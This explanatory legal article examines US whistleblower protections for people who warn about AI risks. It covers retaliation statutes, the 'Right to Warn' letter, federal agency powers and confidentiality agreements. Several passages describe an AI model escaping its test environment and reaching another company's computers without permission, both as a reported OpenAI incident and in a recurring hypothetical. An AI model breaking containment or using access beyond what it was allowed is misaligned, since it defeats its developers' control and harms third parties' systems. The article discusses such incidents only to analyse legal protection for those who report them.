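# Legal protections for AI whistleblowers and technology researchers against employer retaliation, federal surveillance and IRS targeting

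## Who can punish an AI critic, and which laws bind them

In the United States, both employers and the federal government can punish a person who warns that an AI system is dangerous. An employer can dismiss the person, withhold shares or sue. The government can open an investigation, cancel a visa or audit the organisation that published the warning. American law restrains both, but through separate sets of rules that developed at different times and for different purposes. A critic may therefore have good protection against one and very little against the other.

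A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, "generally employees", who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing inside an organisation. Many critics of AI companies fall outside that definition because they have never worked for one.

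This section uses three hypothetical critics of the same company as examples. The first is an engineer at the company who runs safety tests on an unreleased model. In one test the model breaks out of its test environment and reaches another firm's computers, and the managers decide to continue towards release. The second is an independent researcher who has published evidence that the safety filters on the company's chatbot fail in several languages. The researcher lives in the US on a temporary visa. The third is a nonprofit watchdog group with five staff that criticises both the company and the government's dealings with it. The group depends on donations and has 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities.

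### Rules for employers and rules for government

Federal whistleblower statutes are mostly employment law. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) covered forty, which generally protect employees who report misconduct by their employers or take part in an investigation. Congress wrote many of these laws one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. The technology industry has no federal statute of its own. According to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, tech workers may be able to use more general laws, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, but only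 where the facts fit.

These statutes cover retaliation by employers. OSHA, the Labor Department agency that enforces many of them, defines retaliation as firing an employee, or taking any other adverse action, because the employee did something the law protects. An adverse action is one that would discourage a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Examples include demotion, blacklisting, and subtler treatment such as leaving someone out of important meetings or falsely accusing them of poor work. The engineer would have little trouble showing this kind of harm, but would find it harder to show that the warning was protected, because each statute covers only reports on certain subjects to certain recipients.

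Other laws restrain the government. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for protected speech, which courts also call retaliation. It does not bind private companies, so the engineer cannot invoke it against the AI company, even if the dismissal was clearly a response to speech. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for law enforcement. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover the researcher, who is neither. In a September letter to the Treasury, Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) invoked two of tax law's restraints. Section 7217 of the tax code bars senior executive officials from asking the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer, and section 6103 restricts who may see a taxpayer's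 files.

The engineer and the watchdog group therefore need separate legal protections, the engineer against losing a job and the group against political audits. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds describes a position much like the group's, in which an organisation may be able to expose another's illegal acts but fear reprisal from industry leaders or the government. The office notes that most federal whistleblower laws give no rights outside employment.

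Retaliation by employers and by the government can overlap. The government is itself an employer, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most career civil servants in the executive branch, so an engineer who tested models at a federal agency would usually have statutory protection that the engineer at a private company lacks. A private employer can also report a critic to the government. OSHA counts reporting a worker to the police or the immigration authorities as an adverse action. But protection depends largely on the statute, and the House office lists criminal referrals on false pretexts, along with defamation suits, among the tactics that whistleblower laws may not cover. Even a law that forbids such a referral binds only the employer, so the agency that received it can continue its inquiry.

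### What insiders know, and the "Right to Warn" letter

The engineer can give warnings that the other two critics cannot easily give. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that AI companies already use their systems internally, sometimes for a long time before release. They may also have strong reasons to keep their most advanced future systems in-house, for example to automate their own research. Outsiders can probe a product once it is on sale, but they need the company's permission to probe an unreleased model or read an unpublished test report.

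An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests recently broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body. They advocate stronger law, but they are right that there is a gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even where nobody has broken a law, but it covers only government employees.

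Fraud cases suggest how much investigators can miss without inside help. Luskin attributes around 70% of the Justice Department's civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion, to whistleblowers' tips. The comparison with AI is loose, because the law pays many fraud informants a share of the money recovered and a false invoice is easier to prove than a risk that has not yet caused harm.

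*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, shaped the current public debate about AI insiders. Its signatories were thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind by TIME's count. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

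Its argument runs in steps. AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They have financial reasons to avoid oversight, had only weak duties in 2024 to share this knowledge with governments, and had none to share it with civil society. Until effective government oversight exists, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Yet broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, whereas many of the risks in question were not yet subject to regulation. The signatories therefore asked the companies to commit to four principles:

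1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not answer such criticism by interfering with economic benefits that have already vested, such as shares an employee has earned.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
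3. The company will support open criticism and let employees take their concerns to the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request asks the most of a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information needlessly, and that employees should first use an anonymous channel once an adequate one exists. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go public. The signatories did not specify who would judge whether a channel is adequate or has failed. A company could reasonably object that an employee might call the channel a failure just because the board heard the concern and was not persuaded. An employee could reply that, without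 the fourth commitment, a board could keep a warning from the public by delaying its response.

All four requests concern what companies do to their own workers. The letter mentions regulators only as people workers might turn to, not as possible sources of punishment, and independent researchers and watchdog groups would gain no protection even if every company agreed to all of it. The letter also sought promises rather than legislation. Since then, California has passed a law protecting some warnings of catastrophic risk, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

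### What federal agencies can do to a critic

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and threats to national security. Its lowest level of inquiry, the assessment, requires an authorised purpose but no factual basis for suspecting a crime. According to *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency, agents must use the least intrusive method available, but the permitted methods range from public records searches to informants and physical surveillance that requires no court order. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026) reports that agents can also use grand jury subpoenas for information about electronic communications. The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 through 2024. In the category that covers most of them, about 14% led to a preliminary or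 full investigation. Agents need some sign of a crime or security threat to open these investigations, and may then use every lawful method, including undercover operations. The 127,000 assessments covered many kinds of suspected crimes and threats, so the total does not measure the FBI's interest in AI critics.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) controls the border and enforces immigration law inside the country. Its officers can question travellers, search their phones on arrival, and detain and deport people who have no right to stay. Its intelligence office posts officers to fusion centers.

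Fusion centers, which belong to state and local authorities, collect and share information about threats. DHS has supported them with staff, training, security clearances and grants. *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026), a guide for health officials from DHS and NACCHO, describes how officers embedded in the centers send local reports to federal agencies and share federal intelligence with state and local ones. Fusion centers do not prosecute people or revoke visas, but a critic faces the risk that a local report, accurate or not, will reach an agency with those powers.

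The State Department issues visas, and immigration law allows the Secretary of State to revoke one at any time. If the researcher is abroad, revocation prevents them from returning on that visa. If the researcher is in the United States, it can lead to deportation by DHS. Unlike a US citizen, an engineer who works on a visa faces this danger on top of the risk of dismissal.

The IRS can investigate a nonprofit through its civil or criminal side, according to *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026), a guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The civil side can begin with a compliance check, which reviews the forms the group has filed. It can then audit the group, which the IRS calls an examination, by inspecting its books and questioning its officers and staff. An examination can end with the group losing its tax exemption. The criminal side investigates tax crimes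 such as false statements to the IRS. It can use summonses, surveillance and search warrants, and can recommend that the Justice Department prosecute. Examinations and criminal investigations of nonprofits are relatively rare.

Whether the IRS now chooses its targets for political reasons is disputed. Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee contend in their letter that IRS criminal investigators are working with the FBI to scrutinise nonprofits under directives that include NSPM-7, the September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano testified earlier in 2026 that the agency had "never" acted on the President's statements about his political opponents.

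### What tax exemption is worth

A 501(c)(3) group must operate exclusively for purposes the tax code recognises, such as charity or education, and none of its earnings may go to private individuals with a stake in it. It may not take any part in campaigns for or against political candidates, or make lobbying a substantial part of its work. The watchdog group may criticise an AI company as often as it likes, but if it spends much of the year pressing Congress to pass an AI bill, it risks exceeding the lobbying limit, and that would give the IRS a legitimate reason to examine it.

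In return, the group pays no federal income tax on income from its charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts from their own taxable income. The deduction may matter more to a small organisation that spends nearly everything it receives, because such a group has little surplus to tax.

The rules for donors changed in 2026. Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA*, a law firm's summary, explains that people who itemise their deductions can now deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. Suppose a donor with an adjusted gross income of $100,000 and a top tax rate of 22% itemises and gives the watchdog group $5,000. The donor can deduct $4,500 of the gift, which cuts their tax bill by $990. If the group had lost its status, the same gift would save the donor nothing. Some donors who do not itemise can deduct up to $1,000, or $2,000 for a married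 couple filing together. Companies can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 1% of their income. *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Kraschel and York, 2025) notes that the new law also limits the value of itemised deductions for donors in the top tax bracket.

Private foundations can fund a group without 501(c)(3) status, but they generally have to take on extra duties to supervise how it spends the money, and many prefer not to. According to a 2009 IRS manual, many states and localities accept the agency's determination for their own exemptions or require 501(c)(3) status for them. A group that loses its federal exemption may therefore also lose its relief from state income tax or local property tax.

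## When existing law protects an AI employee's report

Employers in every US state except Montana can usually dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. No federal whistleblower law covers private-sector workers in general, so an AI employee fired over a warning needs a specific statute that covers that warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* lists the federal laws, each with its own protected group and procedure for seeking relief. The Occupational Safety and Health Act comes closest to general coverage, but it mainly concerns hazards to workers, while an AI employee's warning may be about danger to the public.

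The laws most likely to help an AI employee fall into three groups. The first, Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act, deals with fraud on investors. The second protects people who work for federal contractors, with 10 U.S.C. 4701 covering the Defense Department and NASA and 41 U.S.C. 4712 covering other agencies. The third is state law. California Labor Code section 1102.5 matters because so many AI companies are based in California, and New York Labor Law section 740 matters because it covers dangers as well as violations of law.

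Under each of them, a report is a protected disclosure only if its content, its recipient and its maker all meet the statute's conditions.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Employees of companies with registered securities, of their consolidated subsidiaries and of some contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules; fraud against shareholders | A supervisor or internal investigator; a federal regulator or law enforcement agency; Congress | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses, legal costs |
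| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, legal costs |
| Contractor provisions (41 U.S.C. 4712 and 10 U.S.C. 4701) | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with federal contracts, grants or funds; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A company official responsible for dealing with misconduct; federal contract managers; an inspector general; GAO; law enforcement; Congress; a court or grand jury | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs |
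| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of federal, state or local law | A supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the violation; a government agency | Reinstatement, damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal costs |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees in New York, and some independent contractors | Violations of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body such as a regulator, legislature or court | Reinstatement or front pay, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages, legal costs |

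None of these laws requires the worker to be right. A reasonable belief is enough.

### Investor fraud and the effect of a stock market listing

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Section 806, as given in the U.S. Code's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to a company that has registered a class of its securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. A privately held AI company usually meets neither condition. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, so its employees can now use section 806. Some parts of Sarbanes-Oxley apply as soon as a company files to go public, but section 806 does not expressly cover companies at that stage, so an employee dismissed while the company prepares to list may have no claim.

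Even at a listed company, a safety warning must concern fraud or a breach of SEC rules to be a protected disclosure. But a listed company has to describe its important risks to investors, and a safety problem can make those descriptions false. Suppose the engineer's company has listed, and its annual report warns that a model could escape from a test environment when the engineer knows that one already has. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw at Google, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed shareholders to sue over a risk that the parent company had presented as hypothetical after it had come about. An engineer who tells a manager that the annual report is misleading for this reason has a much better claim than one who says only that the model is dangerous. The company could answer that the escape was too minor to matter to investors.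 If it had disclosed the escape in full and gone ahead with the release, the engineer would have no fraud to report.

Section 806 also requires the employee to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

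Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects some employees of companies that are not publicly listed. Lawson v. FMR (2014) involved workers at private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, which were public but had no employees of their own. The Supreme Court held that section 806 forbids a public company's contractor to retaliate against the contractor's own employees, as a federal district court summarises the ruling in *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC*. Lower courts have been wary of applying the ruling to every contractor of a listed company, so working for a private AI company that serves a listed cloud provider might not be enough. Later in 2014 a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim of a man who had accused his private employer of overbilling Merck, a listed drug company. His accusation concerned a contractor cheating its client, whereas Congress had been worried about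 public companies deceiving their shareholders. An AI employee relying on Lawson would probably need to show a link between the reported misconduct and the client's shareholders.

Dodd-Frank offers more money and more time to sue than Sarbanes-Oxley, but it protects only people who have gone to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has provided information to the SEC. Someone who reports both to the SEC and to a manager is protected even if the employer retaliates only because of the internal report. Under the SEC's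 rules, the employee must have contacted the agency in writing before the retaliation.

Dodd-Frank can apply to private companies as well as listed ones, because securities law also forbids fraud in private share sales. Luskin points out that AI employees may be able to use it if a company breaks securities law when marketing its technology or seeking investors. For example, an employee who believes that a private laboratory lied to investors about its safety tests could report that to the SEC. Dodd-Frank would not cover an employee who reported a reckless plan but believed that the laboratory had described it truthfully to investors.

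### Danger warnings at federal contractors

The contractor provisions use the same "substantial and specific danger" wording as the Whistleblower Protection Act, and they apply to private employers. Commentators nonetheless often treat the standard as protecting only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues, for instance, contrast the Act with private-sector protections, which they say generally depend on specific forms of wrongdoing.

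Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects federal contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Section 4701 of Title 10 does the same for employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Neither section requires the employee to work on the government contract.

In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. It announced OpenAI's as an "other transaction agreement", a type of deal exempt from many procurement rules. Section 4701 covers contracts and grants, so a company could argue that such an agreement is neither. That argument would be weaker if the company also sold its models to federal agencies under ordinary contracts.

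The law is less clear about how closely the danger must relate to the contract, though the wording favours the employee. In section 4712, mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law must all relate to a federal contract or grant, and waste must involve federal funds, but the section states no such requirement for danger. Section 4701 puts danger in a separate paragraph from the items tied to contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.903 Policy*, which applies the statute to most federal purchasing, also lists danger separately. Read literally, these texts protect a contractor's employee who reports a serious danger from a product the government has never bought.

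Some officials and judges have read the provisions as a whole more narrowly. *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, from the Small Business Administration's Office of Inspector General, describes section 4712 as protecting disclosures "about a Federal grant or contract" and lists reports of danger under that description. This is guidance for people filing complaints and does not bind courts. In *Ficarra v. SourceAmerica* (2020), a federal court in Virginia found that neither contractor provision protected an employee who said his employer was underreporting profits on non-governmental contracts. His report concerned money, so the case did not test the words about danger.

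The most useful ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Sana Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023). Kappouta was a linguist working for a defence contractor in Baghdad. A drunken colleague shoved her at the embassy bar, and she reported it after officials and her employer pressed her to. The company then tried to transfer her and eventually dismissed her. The Defense Department's inspector general found her complaint justified and recommended reinstatement, but the court ruled against her. It held that a violation of law is related to a defence contract only if it is related to the contract's purpose or affects the services the contractor provides, and that the shove, which happened after working hours, met neither condition.

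Kappouta's case concerned violations of law, and the court did not decide how its test would apply to danger. A company would stress the court's reasoning that Congress could not have meant to cover every offence at a contractor. It might argue that, by the same logic, a carmaker's employee should not gain federal protection for a warning about civilian brakes just because the firm also sells trucks to the Army. The complaint procedure gives this argument some support, since an employee must complain to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", and no agency is obviously involved when a danger is unconnected with any contract. An employee could reply that the court based its test on the words "related to a Department contract", which do not appear in the statute's paragraph on danger. The judges also observed that Congress had limited the statute's scope "at each step", but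 every example they quoted came from the items tied to contracts.

The employee's reading of the text is better, but relying on it would be risky. If a federal agency uses the model or has agreed to buy it, the engineer should say so in the report. An escape during testing then bears directly on what the government is buying, so the warning might pass even the Ninth Circuit's stricter test.

Two other limits could defeat an AI employee's claim. First, the provisions exclude intelligence work. The Defense Department's contracting rules, in DFARS *Subpart 203.9*, do not cover a disclosure by an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if it relates to intelligence activity or if the employee discovered the information while serving such an agency. Second, the employee must sue the right company. Barry Angeline worked for a small firm at the bottom of a chain of subcontractors on a disaster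 recovery project and sued the company at the top. In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC*, the court read section 4712 as covering retaliation by a worker's own employer or, at most, by a company with similar authority over the worker. It let his case continue because the company had not yet shown that it lacked such authority. An AI company that signs its federal contracts through a subsidiary might argue that an engineer on the parent's payroll does not work for the contractor.

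Under the contractor provisions, a company may not punish an employee for a protected disclosure even if a federal official asks it to, unless the official has the authority to give a binding order and does so. But the employee's claim is against the company. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* quotes a 2021 investigation in which the Interior Department's inspector general concluded that section 4712 gives no claim against the government itself.

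An employee has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate or dismiss the complaint. The head of the agency then decides whether to order relief. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can generally sue in federal court. According to the Project On Government Oversight's article *Watchdog Finds Majority of Pentagon Whistleblowers Out of Luck*, the Defense Department's inspector general dismissed 91% of one large group of reprisal complaints without investigation between 2013 and 2015. The group included both contractors' employees and civil servants whose complaints belonged with another agency, so the figure is a poor measure of how contractors' employees fared.

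### Proving that the report led to the punishment

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for raising a warning. Sarbanes-Oxley, the contractor provisions and California's law address this by dividing the question of cause into two steps.

The employee must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning that it played some part, even if it wasn't the main reason. The ordinary civil standard of proof applies, so the employee must show that this is more likely than not. Under the contractor provisions, Zuckerman Law explains, it can be enough to show that the person who made the decision knew about the report and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection.

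The employer must then prove that it would have done the same thing if the employee had never made the report. The proof must be clear and convincing, which is a considerably higher standard. In cases under the Whistleblower Protection Act, from which the contractor provisions borrow their test, courts consider how strong the employer's stated reasons are, how strong a motive the decision-makers had to retaliate, and how the employer has treated similar employees who made no report.

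In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not also have to prove that the employer was hostile. Trevor Murray wrote research for investors at the bank UBS and complained that its trading desk was pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him, and a jury found in his favour, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a manager who felt no ill will towards an employee can still have retaliated, for example by dismissing someone whose complaints had made clients uneasy.

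After the ruling, the appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case in 2025 because the judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The appeals court thought this wording let the jury find for Murray because his report was of a kind that might influence an employer, without deciding whether it had influenced UBS.

The two-step test is more favourable to employees than is usual in employment law. According to Zuckerman Law, an employee who claims retaliation under the False Claims Act, which concerns fraud on the government, must show that the punishment would not have happened without the report. New York's section 740 also lacks the two-step test, and it gives an employer a defence if it acted for other reasons.

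### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

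The two-step test would help her a good deal if it applied, although Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Her opposition was known inside the company, and by their account the dismissal followed within weeks. If the people who dismissed her knew of her objections, a court could find that those objections were a contributing factor without first deciding whether the discrimination complaint was true. OpenAI would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court would consider when the colleague complained, how thoroughly the company investigated, whether the people who judged the complaint also wanted adult mode to go ahead, and how the company had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. If the complaint was serious, the investigation was careful and others had been treated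 consistently, OpenAI could win even if some executives had been glad to see her go.

She would find it harder to show that her objections were protected disclosures. OpenAI was a private company in January 2026, so section 806 would not apply in the ordinary way, and Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she had already reported a securities violation to the SEC. In California she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law, for example by exposing children to sexual material that is illegal to give them. If she had argued only that adult mode was unwise or that its age checks were too weak, OpenAI could call that a disagreement about product policy. The contractor provisions might cover a warning of danger to children, but she would have to show that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI counted as a federal contractor. Much would depend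 on exactly what she told the company's managers and how she worded it.

### The engineer's warning to a manager, an agency and a journalist

Suppose the company dismisses the engineer for objecting to the release of the model that escaped, and no law forbids the release. California's SB 53, which protects some warnings of catastrophic risk, is a separate matter.

If the engineer warned only a manager, Dodd-Frank would not help, because of the Digital Realty ruling. Section 806 would help only if the company were publicly listed and the warning concerned fraud or SEC rules. California's law covers reports to a manager, but a lawful release is not a violation. The engineer might have some protection for reporting the escape, because the model entered another firm's computers without permission and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional unauthorised access. The company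 may not have intended the access, and so may have committed no crime, but California's law requires only that the engineer had reasonable cause to believe it had. The engineer could be protected even if the managers already knew about the escape, since the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report can be protected even if it contains nothing new to the recipient. The law would still cover only the report of a suspected break-in. The company could say that it dismissed the engineer for opposing the release, and would try to prove that it would have done so even without the break-in report.

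New York's law and the contractor provisions would protect a warning about the release itself, if the danger was substantial and specific. Zuckerman Law says that a report should set out the nature of the harm, how likely it is and when it may occur. The engineer has good evidence of likelihood, because the model has already escaped once. The nature of the harm is harder to show, because both laws refer to public health or safety, and intruding on a technology firm's servers has not put anyone's health at risk. The engineer would need to explain how the same behaviour could disrupt a hospital or a power grid after release. A general warning that advanced AI may one day threaten humanity would probably be too vague about timing and cause.

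The two laws also differ in where they apply and who can receive the report. New York's law covers reports to any supervisor, but it would not normally protect an engineer in San Francisco. The contractor provisions apply nationwide, but the recipient must be responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. The company's compliance office would almost certainly qualify, but a product manager whose job is to get the model released on time may not.

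An engineer who reports to a government agency has slightly more laws to choose from. Dodd-Frank becomes available, but only for a securities violation reported to the SEC. Section 806 and California's law allow reports to a broad range of agencies, but what the engineer may report stays the same, so neither protects a warning about danger alone. New York's law would cover that warning, but it generally expects the employee to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor first, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.

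Among federal recipients, the contractor provisions cover Congress, inspectors general, GAO, law enforcement and officials who manage the contract, but not every agency with an interest in AI. A federal scientist who evaluates AI models may be the person best able to understand the engineer's warning, yet a report to that scientist may not be protected. Under an earlier version of section 4701, an employee of the defence contractor SAIC told Defense Department staff about misconduct by his co-workers, and SAIC removed him from his projects and dismissed him. POGO's *DoD IG Narrowing Whistleblower Protections* recounts that the department's inspector general decided his reports were not protected disclosures because the people he told were not authorised contracting officials. POGO argued that those staff did help to manage the contract. The engineer could avoid this dispute by sending the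 same warning to an inspector general or a member of Congress.

None of these laws would protect the engineer for speaking only to a journalist, because none lists the press as a recipient. Boeing dismissed two auditors for giving information to a Seattle newspaper, and they sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, arguing that a news story might cause the information to reach the authorities. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2011. If the engineer told an inspector general first and a journalist afterwards, the first disclosure would be protected, but the company could defend the dismissal by proving that it would have dismissed the engineer for the press leak alone.

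Federal employees have more freedom to go to the press than contractors' employees do. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally allows a civil servant to disclose a substantial and specific danger to anyone, including a reporter, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. The government dismissed Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, after she told the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. She won her job back in 2011, after the courts had accepted that her remarks disclosed such a danger. The contractor provisions use the Act's wording on danger and its burden of proof, but they don't protect disclosures to the press.

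## Confidentiality, equity and arbitration agreements

AI companies generally require new employees to sign a confidentiality agreement, and some have asked departing employees to make further promises. These contracts can keep people quiet even where a statute would protect their report, because they may not know that a clause is unenforceable or may not want to risk a lawsuit to prove it. The contracts also put pressure on former employees, who can no longer lose their jobs but may hold most of their savings in the company's shares.

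### Nondisclosure clauses

A nondisclosure clause forbids employees from revealing information that the company treats as confidential. It usually covers much more than trade secrets, which are facts that have economic value because competitors do not know them and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. For example, an email in which a manager dismisses a failed safety test may be confidential under the contract without being a trade secret. An engineer who reveals the email risks a claim for breach of contract, and also one under trade secret law if it contains technical detail.

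SEC Rule 21F-17 makes these clauses unenforceable against reports of possible securities violations made directly to SEC staff. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, says nobody may "take any action to impede" such communication, including enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The main exception protects lawyers' confidential dealings with their clients.

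The SEC can act on a contract's wording alone. Its first such case, in 2015, was against the contractor KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the investigations without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no one the warning had stopped from speaking out, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblower's law firm. In another case, described by Mondaq, the SEC objected to a severance agreement that required employees to state that they had not complained to any federal agency. The SEC has also enforced Rule 21F-17 against several private companies, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, so an AI company is not exempt just because its stock isn't publicly traded.

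Some lawyers doubt that Congress gave the SEC the power to make Rule 21F-17(a). Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* raised the question after seven companies settled cases under the rule. A follow-up in The National Law Review, *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024), cites a federal court decision in New York that had rejected the objection.

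The rule would let the engineer tell the SEC that the company's annual report conceals the model's escape. It would not cover sending the same evidence to a public health agency or a journalist, or telling the SEC about a danger unrelated to securities law.

Federal trade secret law has a broader exception. Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives a person immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. A worker suing over retaliation can use the secret in the case on similar terms. Because the exception applies to suspected violations of any law, the engineer could give a prosecutor the technical records of the break-in at the other firm.

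The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover disclosing secret test results that show an AI system poses a serious but lawful danger. It removes liability only under trade secret law, so a whistleblower could still face other claims, such as one for obtaining the records through unlawful access. A company could also sue for breach of contract, although a court might refuse on public policy grounds to punish a report that Congress meant to permit.

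The immunity may not end a lawsuit early, either. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts let the insurer Unum continue its claim against an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. The court treated the immunity as a defence the employee had to prove, and it did not yet know what the documents contained or how the lawyer planned to use them.

Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer them to a policy that explains it. A company can still sue a worker it failed to notify, but it cannot recover punitive damages or its legal fees from that worker under the federal trade secrets statute.

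California Labor Code section 1102.5 also forbids employers to adopt any rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting violations of law to a government agency or a supervisor. It does not cover warnings about lawful conduct.

### Non-disparagement clauses

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and uses only public information. A former engineer bound by one could breach it by telling a newspaper that the company's published safety plan is too weak.

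California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using these clauses in employment or separation agreements to stop someone from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". These include harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The Act does not restrict who may hear the disclosure, so it can allow a former employee to speak to the press. But the company could argue that a model's intrusion into another firm's servers did not happen "in the workplace", and it can still protect its trade secrets. The Act does not protect criticism of lawful decisions.

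Federal labour law limits severance terms for a different reason, which is to let workers discuss their pay and conditions. In McLaren Macomb (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a Michigan hospital broke the law merely by offering laid-off employees agreements that broadly barred them from disparaging the hospital or revealing the terms. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all of the Board's reasoning, and a later Board could take a narrower view.

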